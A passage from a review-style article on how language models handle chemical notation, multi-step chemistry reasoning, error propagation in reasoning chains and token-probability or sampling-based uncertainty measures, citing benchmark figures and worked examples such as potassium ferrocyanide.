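Hu and colleagues built ChemInsight, the benchmark behind the name-conversion results mentioned earlier, mainly to test multi-step problems in organic chemistry. Ten models each answered its 203 multi-step questions eight times. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, earned 27.8% of the available points, and the weakest earned 11.6%. Chemistry majors at leading universities, whom Hu and colleagues call human experts, earned 36.3%. No model got above 10.7% on a second score, which gives extra credit for completing a series of linked questions.

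The models did about equally well on questions answered in words or a formula, and differed mostly on those answered in SMILES. Differences in SMILES performance accounted for about 82% of the variance in total scores. That figure partly reflects the test's design, because questions that involved generating a structure carried 172 of the 262 points.

ChemInsight's 50 single-step questions isolate the notation problem better. Scores were about 90% on properties but at most 57% on turning common names into SMILES. Even this comparison mixes two skills, because the model has to know a compound's structure before it can write it in SMILES. If the compound is rare, the model may not know the structure.

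Newer models have since superseded GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models in that test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of questions about drug design. According to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the points on its 99 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. Astra earned 95.4% on the part that involves assembling molecules.

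One task was to build a molecule from a given core and two side groups while keeping an 18-atom ring intact. GPT-6 Astra got it right in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna both failed all ten. Sol produced a ring of only 15 atoms, and Luna left the molecule in two unconnected pieces.

Astra earned only about half the points for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. This looks like the reverse of the ChemInsight pattern, but the two benchmarks have very different property questions. A chemist can look up the answers to ChemInsight's single-step questions in a database, whereas MedChemBench's questions require predicting measured or computed values. MedChemBench also supplies the structural diagrams and groups to assemble, so a high score doesn't show that a model can write a compound's SMILES string from its name alone.

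### What changed with reasoning models

Older models could barely read SMILES. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* tested several models on ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions, without access to chemistry software. Models that answered directly got 3% to 7% right, and models that reasoned first got 50% to 57%. GPT-4o correctly counted the carbon atoms in a SMILES string 4% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so 70% to 92% of the time across its low, medium and high effort settings.

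Reasoning models could also write IUPAC names, which earlier general models had failed to do. On a set of simple molecules, each a benzene ring with six common functional groups attached, o3-mini named about 33% correctly at low effort and about 80% at medium and high effort. On a more typical set of 100 drug-like molecules, it named 10% correctly at low effort, 18% at medium and 29% at high, while GPT-4o named none. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named 44% correctly.

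The type of ring affected accuracy more than the size of the molecule did. o3-mini correctly numbered the positions of attached atoms at least 80% of the time on single rings such as benzene, but only about 20% of the time on fused rings, which share a bond, as in naphthalene. Caffeine's two rings are also fused, and their labels overlap in the first string above because ring 2 opens before ring 1 closes.

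Some of the success came from shortcuts. One task was to count the bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms. At high effort, o3-mini got 89% right when the molecules were in canonical SMILES, but accuracy fell by about 40% at every effort setting when the strings started from random atoms. The canonical strings always began at one of the marked atoms, so a model could often estimate the distance from the position of the other. A model that had fully worked out the molecule's graph would do equally well with either string.

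### Which format works best?

A chemist can describe the same structure in several other formats. The table uses acetic acid, the acid in vinegar.

| Format | Acetic acid | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| IUPAC name | ethanoic acid | Naming rules describe the structure in words |
| SMILES | `CC(=O)O` | A path through the atoms |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C2H4O2/c1-2(3)4/h1H3,(H,3,4)` | The formula, then numbered connections, then hydrogens |
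| SELFIES | `[C][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]` | A path whose grammar makes every string a possible molecule |
| MolJSON | Atoms a1 C, a2 C, a3 O, a4 O; bonds a1–a2 single, a2–a3 double, a2–a4 single (abridged) | A list of atoms and a list of bonds |

Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, designed MolJSON, a format for language models, and compared it with the established formats. They used molecules that entered PubChem after GPT-5's release, so the model is less likely to have memorised them. Translating between two formats requires no knowledge of what a compound is called or used for, so these tests come closer than ChemInsight to measuring the effect of notation alone. The table shows the share of molecules that GPT-5 translated exactly.

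| Starting format | To SMILES | To IUPAC name | To MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | – | 43.5% | 92.3% |
| IUPAC name | 43.7% | – | 71.0% |
| MolJSON | 48.3% | 50.3% | – |

GPT-5 was much better at reading SMILES than at writing it. It recovered the complete list of atoms and bonds from 92.3% of the strings, but it wrote a correct string less than half the time, even when it started from a complete MolJSON list. To write SMILES, a model has to choose a path through the molecule, put every branch in the right place and track which rings are still open. In MolJSON, it can list the bonds in any order, and each entry names the two atoms it joins.

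The gap remained when GPT-5 had to design a molecule to a specification, such as two rings with a fluorine and a chlorine atom five bonds apart. It succeeded 95.3% of the time with MolJSON, 76.3% with IUPAC names and 64.0% with SMILES. For fused rings, the figures were 92%, 56% and 42%. But Runcie and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its low effort setting, and ChemIQ suggests that more reasoning would have narrowed the gap.

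SELFIES guarantees valid output, but that doesn't help if the model can't use the format. When asked for 2,100 SELFIES strings, GPT-5-mini returned an empty answer 1,033 times and the correct molecule only 13 times, all of them simple chains without branches or rings. The empty answers were failures, but they contained no false statements about a molecule.

No format is best for everything. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, tested 16 models with nine formats, including CML, an older format that also lists atoms and bonds. The table shows how many of the 16 models did best with each format, counting ties.

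| Task | Best formats |
|---|---|
| Count atoms | InChI (12), CML and MolJSON (9 each) |
| Tell apart molecules with subtly different structures | CML (14), MolJSON (13) |
| Match a molecule to a description | IUPAC name (16), canonical SMILES (13) |
| Recognise the same molecule with a different charge | Canonical SMILES (12), InChI (8) |
| Write a molecule from a description | Canonical SMILES and IUPAC name (9 each) |

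Several of these results have simple explanations. An InChI string contains the molecular formula, so a model can copy the atom counts instead of working them out. SMILES shows a charge as a character. IUPAC names contain words such as "acid" and "amide" that also appear in descriptions. Lists of atoms and bonds, such as CML, work better when the model has to follow the structure itself. For example, GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy at counting hydrogen-bond acceptors and donors rose from 81% with SMILES to 98% with CML.

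MolJSON was clearly the best format for writing molecules in one study but did poorly in the other, probably because the questions differed. Runcie and colleagues specified rings and distances, which translate directly into a list of bonds. Raja and colleagues used written descriptions that often contain fragments of systematic names, which favours IUPAC. Some of the models they tested were also too narrowly specialised. ChemDFM-R-14B, a chemistry model, wrote valid SMILES 97.6% of the time but produced no valid molecules in CML, MolJSON or InChI.

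### When one molecule gets different answers

Changing the notation is like rewording the question. A correct answer in one notation suggests that the model knows the fact, unless it guessed. If it does know the fact, a wrong answer in another notation must come from misreading that notation or failing to connect it to what the model knows.

Saadi and Wang tested seven open models on 896 approved drugs. The models stated a drug's medical use correctly 23% to 44% of the time when the question gave its common name, but 1% to 4% of the time when it gave the SMILES string. When the question was whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, accuracy was 13 to 28 percentage points higher with SMILES than with the common name. These results would be expected if a model recalls uses through names and reads rings from structures.

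Adding the correct name next to the SMILES string restored 92% to 99% of the lost accuracy. The researchers also copied an internal state from a run that used the name into a run that used SMILES, much as Ruscio and Thompson did with trivia questions. In six of the seven models, this made the correct answer at least as probable as it had been with the name. Copying a state from a question about a different drug made the correct answer less probable. The models had therefore stored many of the facts they failed to give.

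Saadi and Wang argue that the models often recognise the drug from its SMILES string but still can't recall the fact. The evidence is good for the chemistry-specialised models but weaker for the general ones. The four general models tested could write the correct name for only one to seven of the 896 drugs. They do better on a test with two options per question, where a drug counts as recognised if the model picks the right name three times in a row. But random guessing would pass one drug in eight, or 112 of the 896. For general models, the simpler explanation for most of the gap is that they don't know which drug the string describes.

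The models also often missed contradictions between a string and a name. When a prompt paired one drug's SMILES string with another drug's name, they usually took the drug's identity from the name but answered the benzene question from the string. When asked directly whether a string and a name matched, they rejected only 18% to 43% of wrong names that belonged to similar molecules. A user who pasted in the wrong string could therefore get an answer that combines facts about two compounds, with no warning.

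If a question has only one correct answer and a model answers it differently under two notations, at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake in both notations. All seven models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and a stronger reasoning model might work out the drug's name from the string before recalling its use. A mistake in the name would still carry over into the answer.

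### Tokens, training or graph reasoning?

The errors could come from the way tokenizers split chemical strings, from too little training on the notation, or from difficulty reasoning about graphs. A few experiments help separate these causes.

Runcie and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same shortest-path problems in three formats. It solved 98.5% with MolJSON, 92.2% with SMILES and 82.7% with IUPAC names. The paths were the same in every format, so the MolJSON score shows that GPT-5 can follow a graph once it has one. Most of its errors with SMILES and IUPAC names came from recovering the graph from the text. This recovery also lengthened its answers, which averaged 1,854 tokens with SMILES and 1,021 with MolJSON.

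The basic design of language models allows them to match distant ring labels. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) examined the attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens, in a model that writes SMILES. One head directed 31% of its attention to the digit that opened the ring, and disabling another reduced the share of valid strings to about 25%. The model had evidently learned to connect the two ends of a ring, although a valid string can still describe the wrong molecule.

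Kalamkar and colleagues showed that tokenization matters by changing the vocabulary while keeping the training text the same. But tokenization doesn't set a fixed limit on performance. In ChemIQ, o3-mini named far more molecules at high effort than at low effort, even though more reasoning doesn't change how a tokenizer splits the input. In *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2025) got high accuracy by training small general models on exercises about structure, without building a new chemical vocabulary. They generated the answers with RDKit, so they needed no laboratory work. The table compares GPT-4o, which saw five worked examples, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 50,000 molecules for each task.

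| Task | GPT-4o | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Count rings of a given size | 60% | 87% |
| Measure the longest carbon chain | 29% | 99% |
| Rewrite a string in canonical form | 11% | 95% |
| Join two fragments into one molecule | 19% | 90% |

The test molecules were new to the trained model, though they came from the same database as the training set. *Back to Basics* (2026) similarly trains models to translate between SMILES and written lists of connected atoms.

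These results suggest that poorly fitting tokens make SMILES harder to learn, but not impossible. Lack of training examples is also part of the problem, but it can't explain why GPT-5 did better with MolJSON, which didn't exist when OpenAI trained the model, than with SMILES strings and IUPAC names, which are common in public databases. For a model that strong, the main difficulty seems to be converting between a graph and a notation with strict rules, especially when writing. A more direct test would be to train the same model with several tokenizers on increasing numbers of molecules, then compare how well each version reads and writes molecules that weren't in its training data.

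Training on too few molecules can make the errors harder to spot. Deng and Morris (2026), in *MolReps*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to convert between formats, using about 7,000 questions about only 200 molecules. Its accuracy on held-out questions about those same molecules rose from 4% to 75%. On 20 unfamiliar molecules, accuracy stayed at 3% to 4%, so the model had mostly learned those particular 200 molecules and not the rules of the notation. However, the share of its answers about unfamiliar molecules that described a possible molecule rose from 20% to 58%. Chemistry software would have rejected most of its wrong answers as invalid before training, but afterwards more than half of all its answers were valid descriptions of the wrong molecule.

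## What happens to an error once it is inside a chain of reasoning?

A language model writes each step of its reasoning from the question and the steps it has already written. If one of those steps contains a wrong formula, nothing in the text marks it as wrong. In the prussiate answer, the model's only mistake was the formula in step 1, which made the final answer 12% too high.

The damage from an error depends on what the later steps calculate. The table shows the effect of the same wrong formula on three questions about 80 grams of the dry salt.

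| Question | With K₃[Fe(CN)₆] | With K₄[Fe(CN)₆] | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many moles of the salt? | 0.243 | 0.217 | 12% too high |
| How many moles of potassium ions? | 0.729 | 0.869 | 16% too low |
| What do half of the moles weigh? | 40 g | 40 g | None |

The model calculates too many moles of salt because its molar mass is too low, but too few potassium ions because its formula has three potassium atoms instead of four. In the last question, the model divides by the wrong molar mass and then multiplies by it, so the error cancels. Checking only the final answer can therefore miss a wrong step.

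### Where chemical reasoning goes wrong

In *Structured Chemistry Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to classify these failures. They gave GPT-4 college-level problems in quantum and physical chemistry, which typically take about four steps to solve, and found four types of error.

| Type | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant knowledge | Using a general wavelength formula where the problem needs de Broglie's | 25.9% |
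| Incorrect knowledge | Writing the equilibrium constant for N₂O as [N₂O]/([N₂][O₂]) | 13.7% |
| Reasoning error | Misjudging how the amounts of the gases change as they react | About 35% |
| Calculation error | Making an arithmetic slip | About 25% |

The shares describe 113 wrong answers that remained after the researchers applied StructChem, their own prompting method. StructChem tells GPT-4 to write down the formulas it needs, solve the problem step by step and then review both. Three doctoral students with a chemistry background classified the errors by hand. About 40% of the errors began with a formula that was irrelevant or written incorrectly, and GPT-4 made the first mistake about twice as often as the second.

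Such a mistake can carry through to the equilibrium constant, which compares the concentrations of products and starting materials once a reaction has settled. For the balanced reaction 2N₂ + O₂ ⇌ 2N₂O, the correct expression is [N₂O]²/([N₂]²[O₂]). Suppose the concentrations are 0.04 for N₂, 0.02 for O₂ and 0.01 for N₂O, in moles per litre. The correct constant is then about 3.1. GPT-4's version gives 12.5, four times the correct value, although the model may have done every multiplication correctly.

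Reviewing the work can introduce errors too. GPT-4 sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so StructChem rejects any revision that lowers the model's stated confidence. This rule raised average accuracy from 42.9% to 45.2%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail, but the four types are still useful for describing a broken chain.

Newer benchmarks use questions in which each step depends on the one before. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2026) presents ChemComp, a set of 1,188 questions that each require one to four linked facts, or "hops". A model has to identify the compound in one hop before it can answer the next, so an early mistake leads it to reason about the wrong compound. Thirteen models, including GPT-5, averaged 34% without reference material and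 66% when the prompt contained every passage they needed. Supplying the facts removed about half of the errors, so the rest must have another cause, such as misreading a passage or linking the facts wrongly.

Accuracy generally fell as the number of hops rose, as it would if errors accumulated, although the models did about equally well with two hops and three. Flawed questions probably explain some of the fall, because questions with more hops were more likely to have problems. Chemists who reviewed 120 of the questions rated 10% as poor, mostly because more than one answer was valid.

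*Beyond Chemical QA* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemCoTBench, a benchmark that breaks work on molecules into small operations. Its 1,495 questions cover 22 tasks, from counting functional groups to predicting reactions. In the editing tasks, a model adds, deletes or substitutes a functional group. Substituting a group amounts to deleting one and adding another. If errors simply accumulated, a model's success rate at substitution would be roughly its success rate at adding multiplied by its rate at deleting.

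| Model | Add | Delete | Expected for substitute | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85% | 85% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 70% | 49% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 55% | 36% | 80% |

The prediction works for Gemini 2.5 Pro but is far too low for the other two models. They may treat a substitution as a single change, or the separate questions on adding and deleting may be harder. The scores are noisy because editing makes up only about 6% of the benchmark. Even so, a model's accuracy on separate steps is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy when it combines them.

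One of the worked examples in *Beyond Chemical QA* contains an error in its reasoning. The problem is to predict what benzene and chloroethane form in the presence of aluminium chloride. Partway through, the printed reasoning switches from chloroethane to chloromethane and has benzene attack a methyl carbocation, a positively charged group with only one carbon. That would produce toluene, but the final answer is ethylbenzene, which is correct, so anyone who graded only the answer would miss the mistake.

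ChemComp and ChemCoTBench grade only the answer. *ChemArgus* (2026), a newer chemistry benchmark, criticises the field's earlier tests for this, because they can show that a model is wrong but not where it went wrong. Its grading guides cover the steps of a derivation. But two careful graders could disagree about a step that builds on an earlier error. In the prussiate answer, the total in step 2 is right for the formula from step 1 but wrong for the compound in the question. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a reasoning benchmark that includes chemistry, avoids this disagreement by asking only for the earliest wrong step.

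### Why does the wrong name become more probable?

The probability a model gives to a wrong term can also rise as the chain goes on. Liu and colleagues report that in the prussiate answer, the probability of "potassium ferricyanide" rose from 0.72 in step 1 to 0.81 in step 2 and 1.0 in step 3. The model received no new information about the compound between these steps. If this happens generally, a detector that looks for low probabilities has its best chance of catching a wrong term at its first mention.

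*ChemAU* gives an explanation specific to technical language. Chemical names are rare in general models' training data, so the models give them low probabilities at first. Once a name has appeared, the model treats it as "active vocabulary" and raises its probability to keep the text on topic. *ChemAU* therefore adds more to the uncertainty scores of earlier steps than to those of later ones.

A simpler explanation is that language models give a higher probability to almost anything that has already appeared. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that when a sentence recurred in ordinary text, the probability of its words rose almost every time. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) traced this tendency to training text. In English Wikipedia, the more often a word has occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. A model that learns to predict such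 text will learn to expect repetition in any subject, including chemistry.

*ChemAU* illustrates the rise with a single example, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. By step 3, the model is writing "potassium ferricyanide" in a sentence where almost no other name would fit. A fair test would track correct chemical names, wrong chemical names and everyday phrases over the same number of mentions. Both explanations could also be true, because the probability of a rare name can rise further if it starts low.

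Broader experiments support repetition as the main cause. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into a conversation as if the model had already given them, then asked the question again. They sampled 50 answers to each of 50 questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and measured how widely the answers spread over the four options using entropy, which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks all four equally often. The table shows results for three of the seven models.

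| Wrong answers already in the conversation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Five | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Ten | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Repeating answers that the researchers had picked at random from the wrong options made the models more consistent. After ten repeats, at least 75% of each model's wrong choices matched the planted answer. Entropy also fell when the planted answers were correct, so greater consistency is not evidence that an answer is true. The repeats were complete answers in separate conversation turns, so a chemical name that recurs within a chain of reasoning may have a weaker effect.

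Something similar happens within a chain when models reason about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) describes a model that answered "3 inches" when the correct answer was 2. The model's probability for the wrong answer rose as its reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. By the end of a chain, the probability mostly measures how well the answer fits the reasoning before it. Longer chains tended to go with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't cause the rise.

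Reasoning for longer can also entrench a mistake. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude as effort rose from low to high.

The rise is not universal, though. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This gap grew from 0.186 at the start of a chain to 0.312 at step 7, while average confidence stayed nearly constant. The study had no labels for whether individual steps were correct. Chains that reach a seventh step probably come from harder problems, which would widen the gap without any change in how the model treats its earlier words.

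### Do errors produce new errors?

An error can carry through later steps that are themselves correct, as when a model does correct arithmetic on a wrong formula. The first error may also lead the model to make new ones. This is usually called snowballing, after *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built questions that often led ChatGPT and GPT-4 to state a wrong answer and then support it with a false claim. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

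*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing claim by claim in long factual answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the chance that a claim was unsupported was about 29% after a supported claim and about 50% after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.08, partly because it made so many errors even after supported claims.

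A model with little knowledge of a topic will make several errors in a row even if none of them causes the next. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by looking at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but some parts of an answer can still be harder than others. In a further experiment, a stronger model monitored the text as it was generated, and the method steered the weaker model away from tokens to which the two models assigned unusually different probabilities. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result shows that later errors are avoidable, but the steering also brings in the stronger model's knowledge, so it doesn't prove that the first false claim caused the others.

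The paper's title also needs qualification, because larger models had a steeper relative rise in errors over the course of an answer but still made fewer errors. On one set of open-ended questions, the share of unsupported claims rose from about 63% to 72% for the smallest Qwen3 model and from about 11% to 28% for the largest. The study covered biographies and general topics but not reasoning chains.

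*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a task closer to a calculation. Models repeatedly looked up numbers and added them to a running total, and mistakes in the visible history made further mistakes more likely. Asking the models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. Hiding older turns helped a lot, but that works only when the model no longer needs them. In the prussiate calculation, hiding step 1 would also hide the formula.

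According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up study, the original experiments found that larger models were no less prone to this effect, while models that reason before answering did not show it. Current reasoning models may therefore be less likely to make new mistakes just because they have already made one. They can still carry a wrong formula forward, because each later step can be correct for that formula.

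### False reasoning beside correct answers

If errors always spread, a false statement in the reasoning should lead to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by comparing the reasoning with the molecules involved. They used four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether-0 specialise in chemistry, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a general reasoning model. Each model answered 16,107 prompts from twelve task variants:

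- writing a molecule from a written description, or caption (3,300 prompts)
- describing a given molecule (3,300)
- retrosynthesis, which means working back from a product to its starting materials (5,007)
- nine tasks that involve designing, editing or optimising molecules (4,500)

The study sorts errors by where they occur and what they conflict with.

| | In the reasoning | In the final answer |
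|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The reasoning contradicts itself | The molecule is invalid or breaks a condition in the question |
| Extrinsic | The reasoning mentions a structure that none of the relevant molecules contains | The molecule differs from the reference or the task's requirements |

An overall hallucination score weights intrinsic errors at 0.15 in the reasoning and 0.25 in the answer, and extrinsic errors at 0.25 in the reasoning and 0.35 in the answer. Because errors in the final answer carry 60% of the weight, the score partly measures ordinary accuracy. The extrinsic errors in the reasoning, which are the fabricated claims, are the more informative measure here.

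To find fabricated claims about functional groups, a program searches the reasoning for the groups' names and synonyms, then uses RDKit to look for each group in the molecular graph. Suppose a model has to write aspirin's structure from a description, and its reasoning mentions an ester, a carboxylic acid and an amine. Aspirin contains the ester and the acid, but it has no amine because it has no nitrogen. If the description and the model's answer don't contain an amine either, the claim is fabricated. One of the three claims is then unsupported, and for this task the study multiplies that fraction by 75 to get a fabrication score of 25.

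Chem-R's results on the caption task divide as follows. The figures for wrong answers come from subtracting the published shares.

| Chem-R's answer | No fabricated claim found | At least one fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% |

Chem-R got 41% of the molecules exactly right. About 31% of its correct answers came with a fabricated claim, compared with about 37% of its wrong ones. The average fabrication score was 6.4 for correct answers and 6.8 for wrong ones. The correlation between score and correctness was below 0.02 in size, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations were also weak for describing molecules (−0.04) and for retrosynthesis (−0.05).

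This near-independence comes partly from the definition, which never counts a group as fabricated if it appears in the model's own answer. Suppose the model wrongly decides that a molecule contains an amine and then includes an amine in its answer. The error has spread from the reasoning to the answer, but the program treats the claim as supported. The measure therefore misses many of the errors that spread, and so undercounts errors in the reasoning behind wrong answers. The 31% figure doesn't have this problem, because when the answer is exactly correct, the model's answer and the reference are the same molecule.

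All four models fabricated often. Even the best fabricated about 14% of its claims, and the models' semantic entropy, a measure of how much their sampled answers differ in meaning, did not track fabrication. Chem-R's training history suggests why correct answers did not come with correct reasoning. The general Llama model it started from fabricated 34.7% of its claims. Training on worked chemical reasoning lowered this to 22.1%, but further training that rewarded correct answers left it at 22.6%. Such training gives a chain the same reward for reaching the correct molecule, however many false claims the chain contains. Li and colleagues later reduced the rate to 4.3% by withholding the reward for a correct answer when the reasoning contained a fabrication.

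### Which parts of the chain affect the answer?

Correlations can't show whether a model uses what it writes, so Li and colleagues changed parts of the text before correct answers and had the models write the answers again. In one test, they replaced the names of functional groups in the reasoning with wrong ones. In another, they did the same in the question. Where Chem-R had drafted part of a molecule in SMILES during its reasoning, they also tried replacing the draft with a valid but wrong structure. The table shows how often Chem-R's correct answers became wrong.

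| Correct answers tested | Change | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 669 answers tested both ways | Wrong functional groups in the reasoning | 5.1% (34) |
| | Wrong functional group in the question | 41.3% (276) |
| Answers with a SMILES draft | Wrong functional groups in the reasoning | 5.7% |
| | Wrong SMILES draft | 11.4% |

For comparison, replacing the names of functional groups in the reasoning with harmless synonyms made 2.3% of answers wrong in a larger set of about 4,950. The wrong names therefore had only a small effect beyond that of rewording. In the matched tests, changes to the question did much more damage than changes to the reasoning for all three models and both groups of tasks.

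The chain as a whole still mattered. When the researchers replaced it with the reasoning for a different molecule, about 30% of Chem-R's correct answers became wrong. The drafted SMILES seems to be one part of the chain that helped. A wrong draft did more harm than a blank placeholder, which suggests that the model followed the wrong structure rather than merely lacking the right one. In most of these chains the draft was only a fragment of the molecule, so the model wasn't simply copying an answer it had already written out. Corrupting the fragment still turned 11.5% of answers wrong.

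Li and colleagues call the chain a "scratchpad", a place where the model keeps partial results it may use later. Models differ in what they write there. ChemDFM-R drafted SMILES in only 8% of its correct chains and seemed to rely more on names, positions and the molecule's overall framework. Even for Chem-R, corrupting the draft left almost 89% of the answers intact, so the question was still the model's main source of information.

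These results show that an error does not always propagate. The model can ignore a false sentence in its reasoning and go back to the question. That also makes the reasoning less useful to a chemist, who might trust or reject a molecule because of a functional group the model invented.

### When does a wrong step still spoil the answer?

A model can only go back to the question if the question contains what it needs. In the caption task, the description usually contains a lot of detail about the molecule, so the model can work out the structure again even if its reasoning names the wrong group. The prussiate question gives only an old trade name and a mass. The formula first appears in step 1 and the molar mass in step 2, so a model that divides by the molar mass in step 3 has to use the number it wrote or work it out again. Working it out again won't help if the model doesn't know what the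 trade name means.

Li and colleagues checked whether repetition of the question explained their result. Corrupting a claim had little effect on the probability of the correct answer even when the model had derived the claim. But a derived claim about a molecule usually still follows from the description, whereas 329.24 g/mol follows only from the wrong formula. Their tasks involved writing and describing molecules, so they didn't test a chain in which each number depends on the one before it.

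Inserting wrong functional groups into reasoning the model had already finished may also understate how errors spread, because the rest of the chain still pointed to the correct molecule. When a model makes the mistake itself, it writes later steps that agree with the mistake. By step 3 of the prussiate answer, the wrong name, formula and molar mass were all consistent with one another.

Other limits affect the size of the estimates. All four models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might fabricate less or detect more of its mistakes. The program checks only explicit claims about structure, so it can't assess a reaction mechanism, a number or a fact that the reasoning takes for granted. One of the researchers checked 257 of the claims the program extracted and confirmed 249 of them, a precision of 96.9%. Nobody counted the claims the program missed, so its recall is unknown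 and the true share of correct answers with false reasoning could be higher than 31%.

When a calculation builds on a formula, we can expect an error in the formula to carry through mainly because the later arithmetic depends on it. Once the model has accepted the wrong formula, K₃[Fe(CN)₆], it will reach the wrong answer of 0.243 moles unless it makes a second mistake or returns to step 1. The same dependence makes the error easy to repair if it is caught early. In the *ChemAU* example, a small chemistry model supplies the correct formula, K₄[Fe(CN)₆], after step 1, and the general model then works out the correct answer by itself.

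## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal the error?

Supplying the right formula after step 1 corrects the prussiate answer, but a detector first has to flag step 1 as doubtful. One approach is to look for signs of uncertainty in the model itself, which requires no database or chemist. Researchers use the model's token probabilities, compare several of its answers, ask it how confident it is, or examine its internal states.

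An invented example can illustrate all of these measures. Suppose someone asks a model what yellow prussiate of potash is. It replies "The salt is potassium ferricyanide" and gives the tokens these probabilities:

| Token | The | salt | is | potassium | ferri | cyanide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The 0.60 probability for "ferri" is the only sign of doubt about the chemistry. Most of the remaining probability goes to "ferro", which would have made the answer correct.

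### Measures based on token probabilities

The simplest measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which gives 0.40 here. The product falls as a sentence gets longer, even if the meaning stays the same. If the model had written "The salt in question is potassium ferricyanide", with probabilities of 0.50 for "in" and 0.95 for "question", the product would have been 0.19.

A length-normalised score corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. The short sentence then scores 0.86 and the long one 0.81. But the high probabilities of the easy tokens now mask uncertainty about the difficult one. If the probability of "ferri" fell to 0.20, the short sentence would still score 0.72.

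Another measure, written max(−log p), is the negative logarithm of the least likely token's probability. All the examples here use natural logarithms, so "ferri" gives 0.51. In the longer sentence, however, the least likely token is "in", with a value of 0.69. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 would pass the short sentence and flag the long one because of a harmless choice of words.

Some researchers give more weight to the tokens that most affect the meaning. They use a second model to compare the sentence with and without each token, and give a token a high weight if removing it changes the meaning a lot. Liu and colleagues report that this works well for everyday sentences but poorly in chemistry, because the second model was trained on too little chemical text to identify the important tokens.

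These measures need only one answer from the model, but they also need its token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The measure in *ChemAU*, which adjusts the least likely token's score according to the step's position, also needs these probabilities.

### Comparing several answers

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. A setting called the temperature controls how much the answers vary. Suppose the model answers the prussiate question ten times:

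| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| potassium ferricyanide | 4 |
| K₃[Fe(CN)₆] | 2 |
| potassium ferrocyanide | 3 |
| potassium hexacyanoferrate(II) | 1 |

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. It is 40% if only identical text counts as the same answer. But the first two rows describe one compound and the last two describe another, so grouping the samples by meaning splits them six to four and raises agreement to 60%. Kalai and colleagues tested the smallest possible version of this check, in which a model declined to answer if its two attempts disagreed.

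Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings spread. A program groups the samples into clusters with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of samples in each cluster. For the six-to-four split, H = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten samples had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed. Treating the four wordings as four meanings would give 1.28, almost twice the correct value. *Position*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty as clustering, makes this point in general terms: poor clustering can split one belief into several and make a model look less certain than it is.

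*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that two answers are usually treated as having the same meaning if each entails the other. A separate language model labels each pair of answers as entailment, neutral or contradiction. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the program then assigns the answers to clusters greedily, without going back to look for a better overall grouping.

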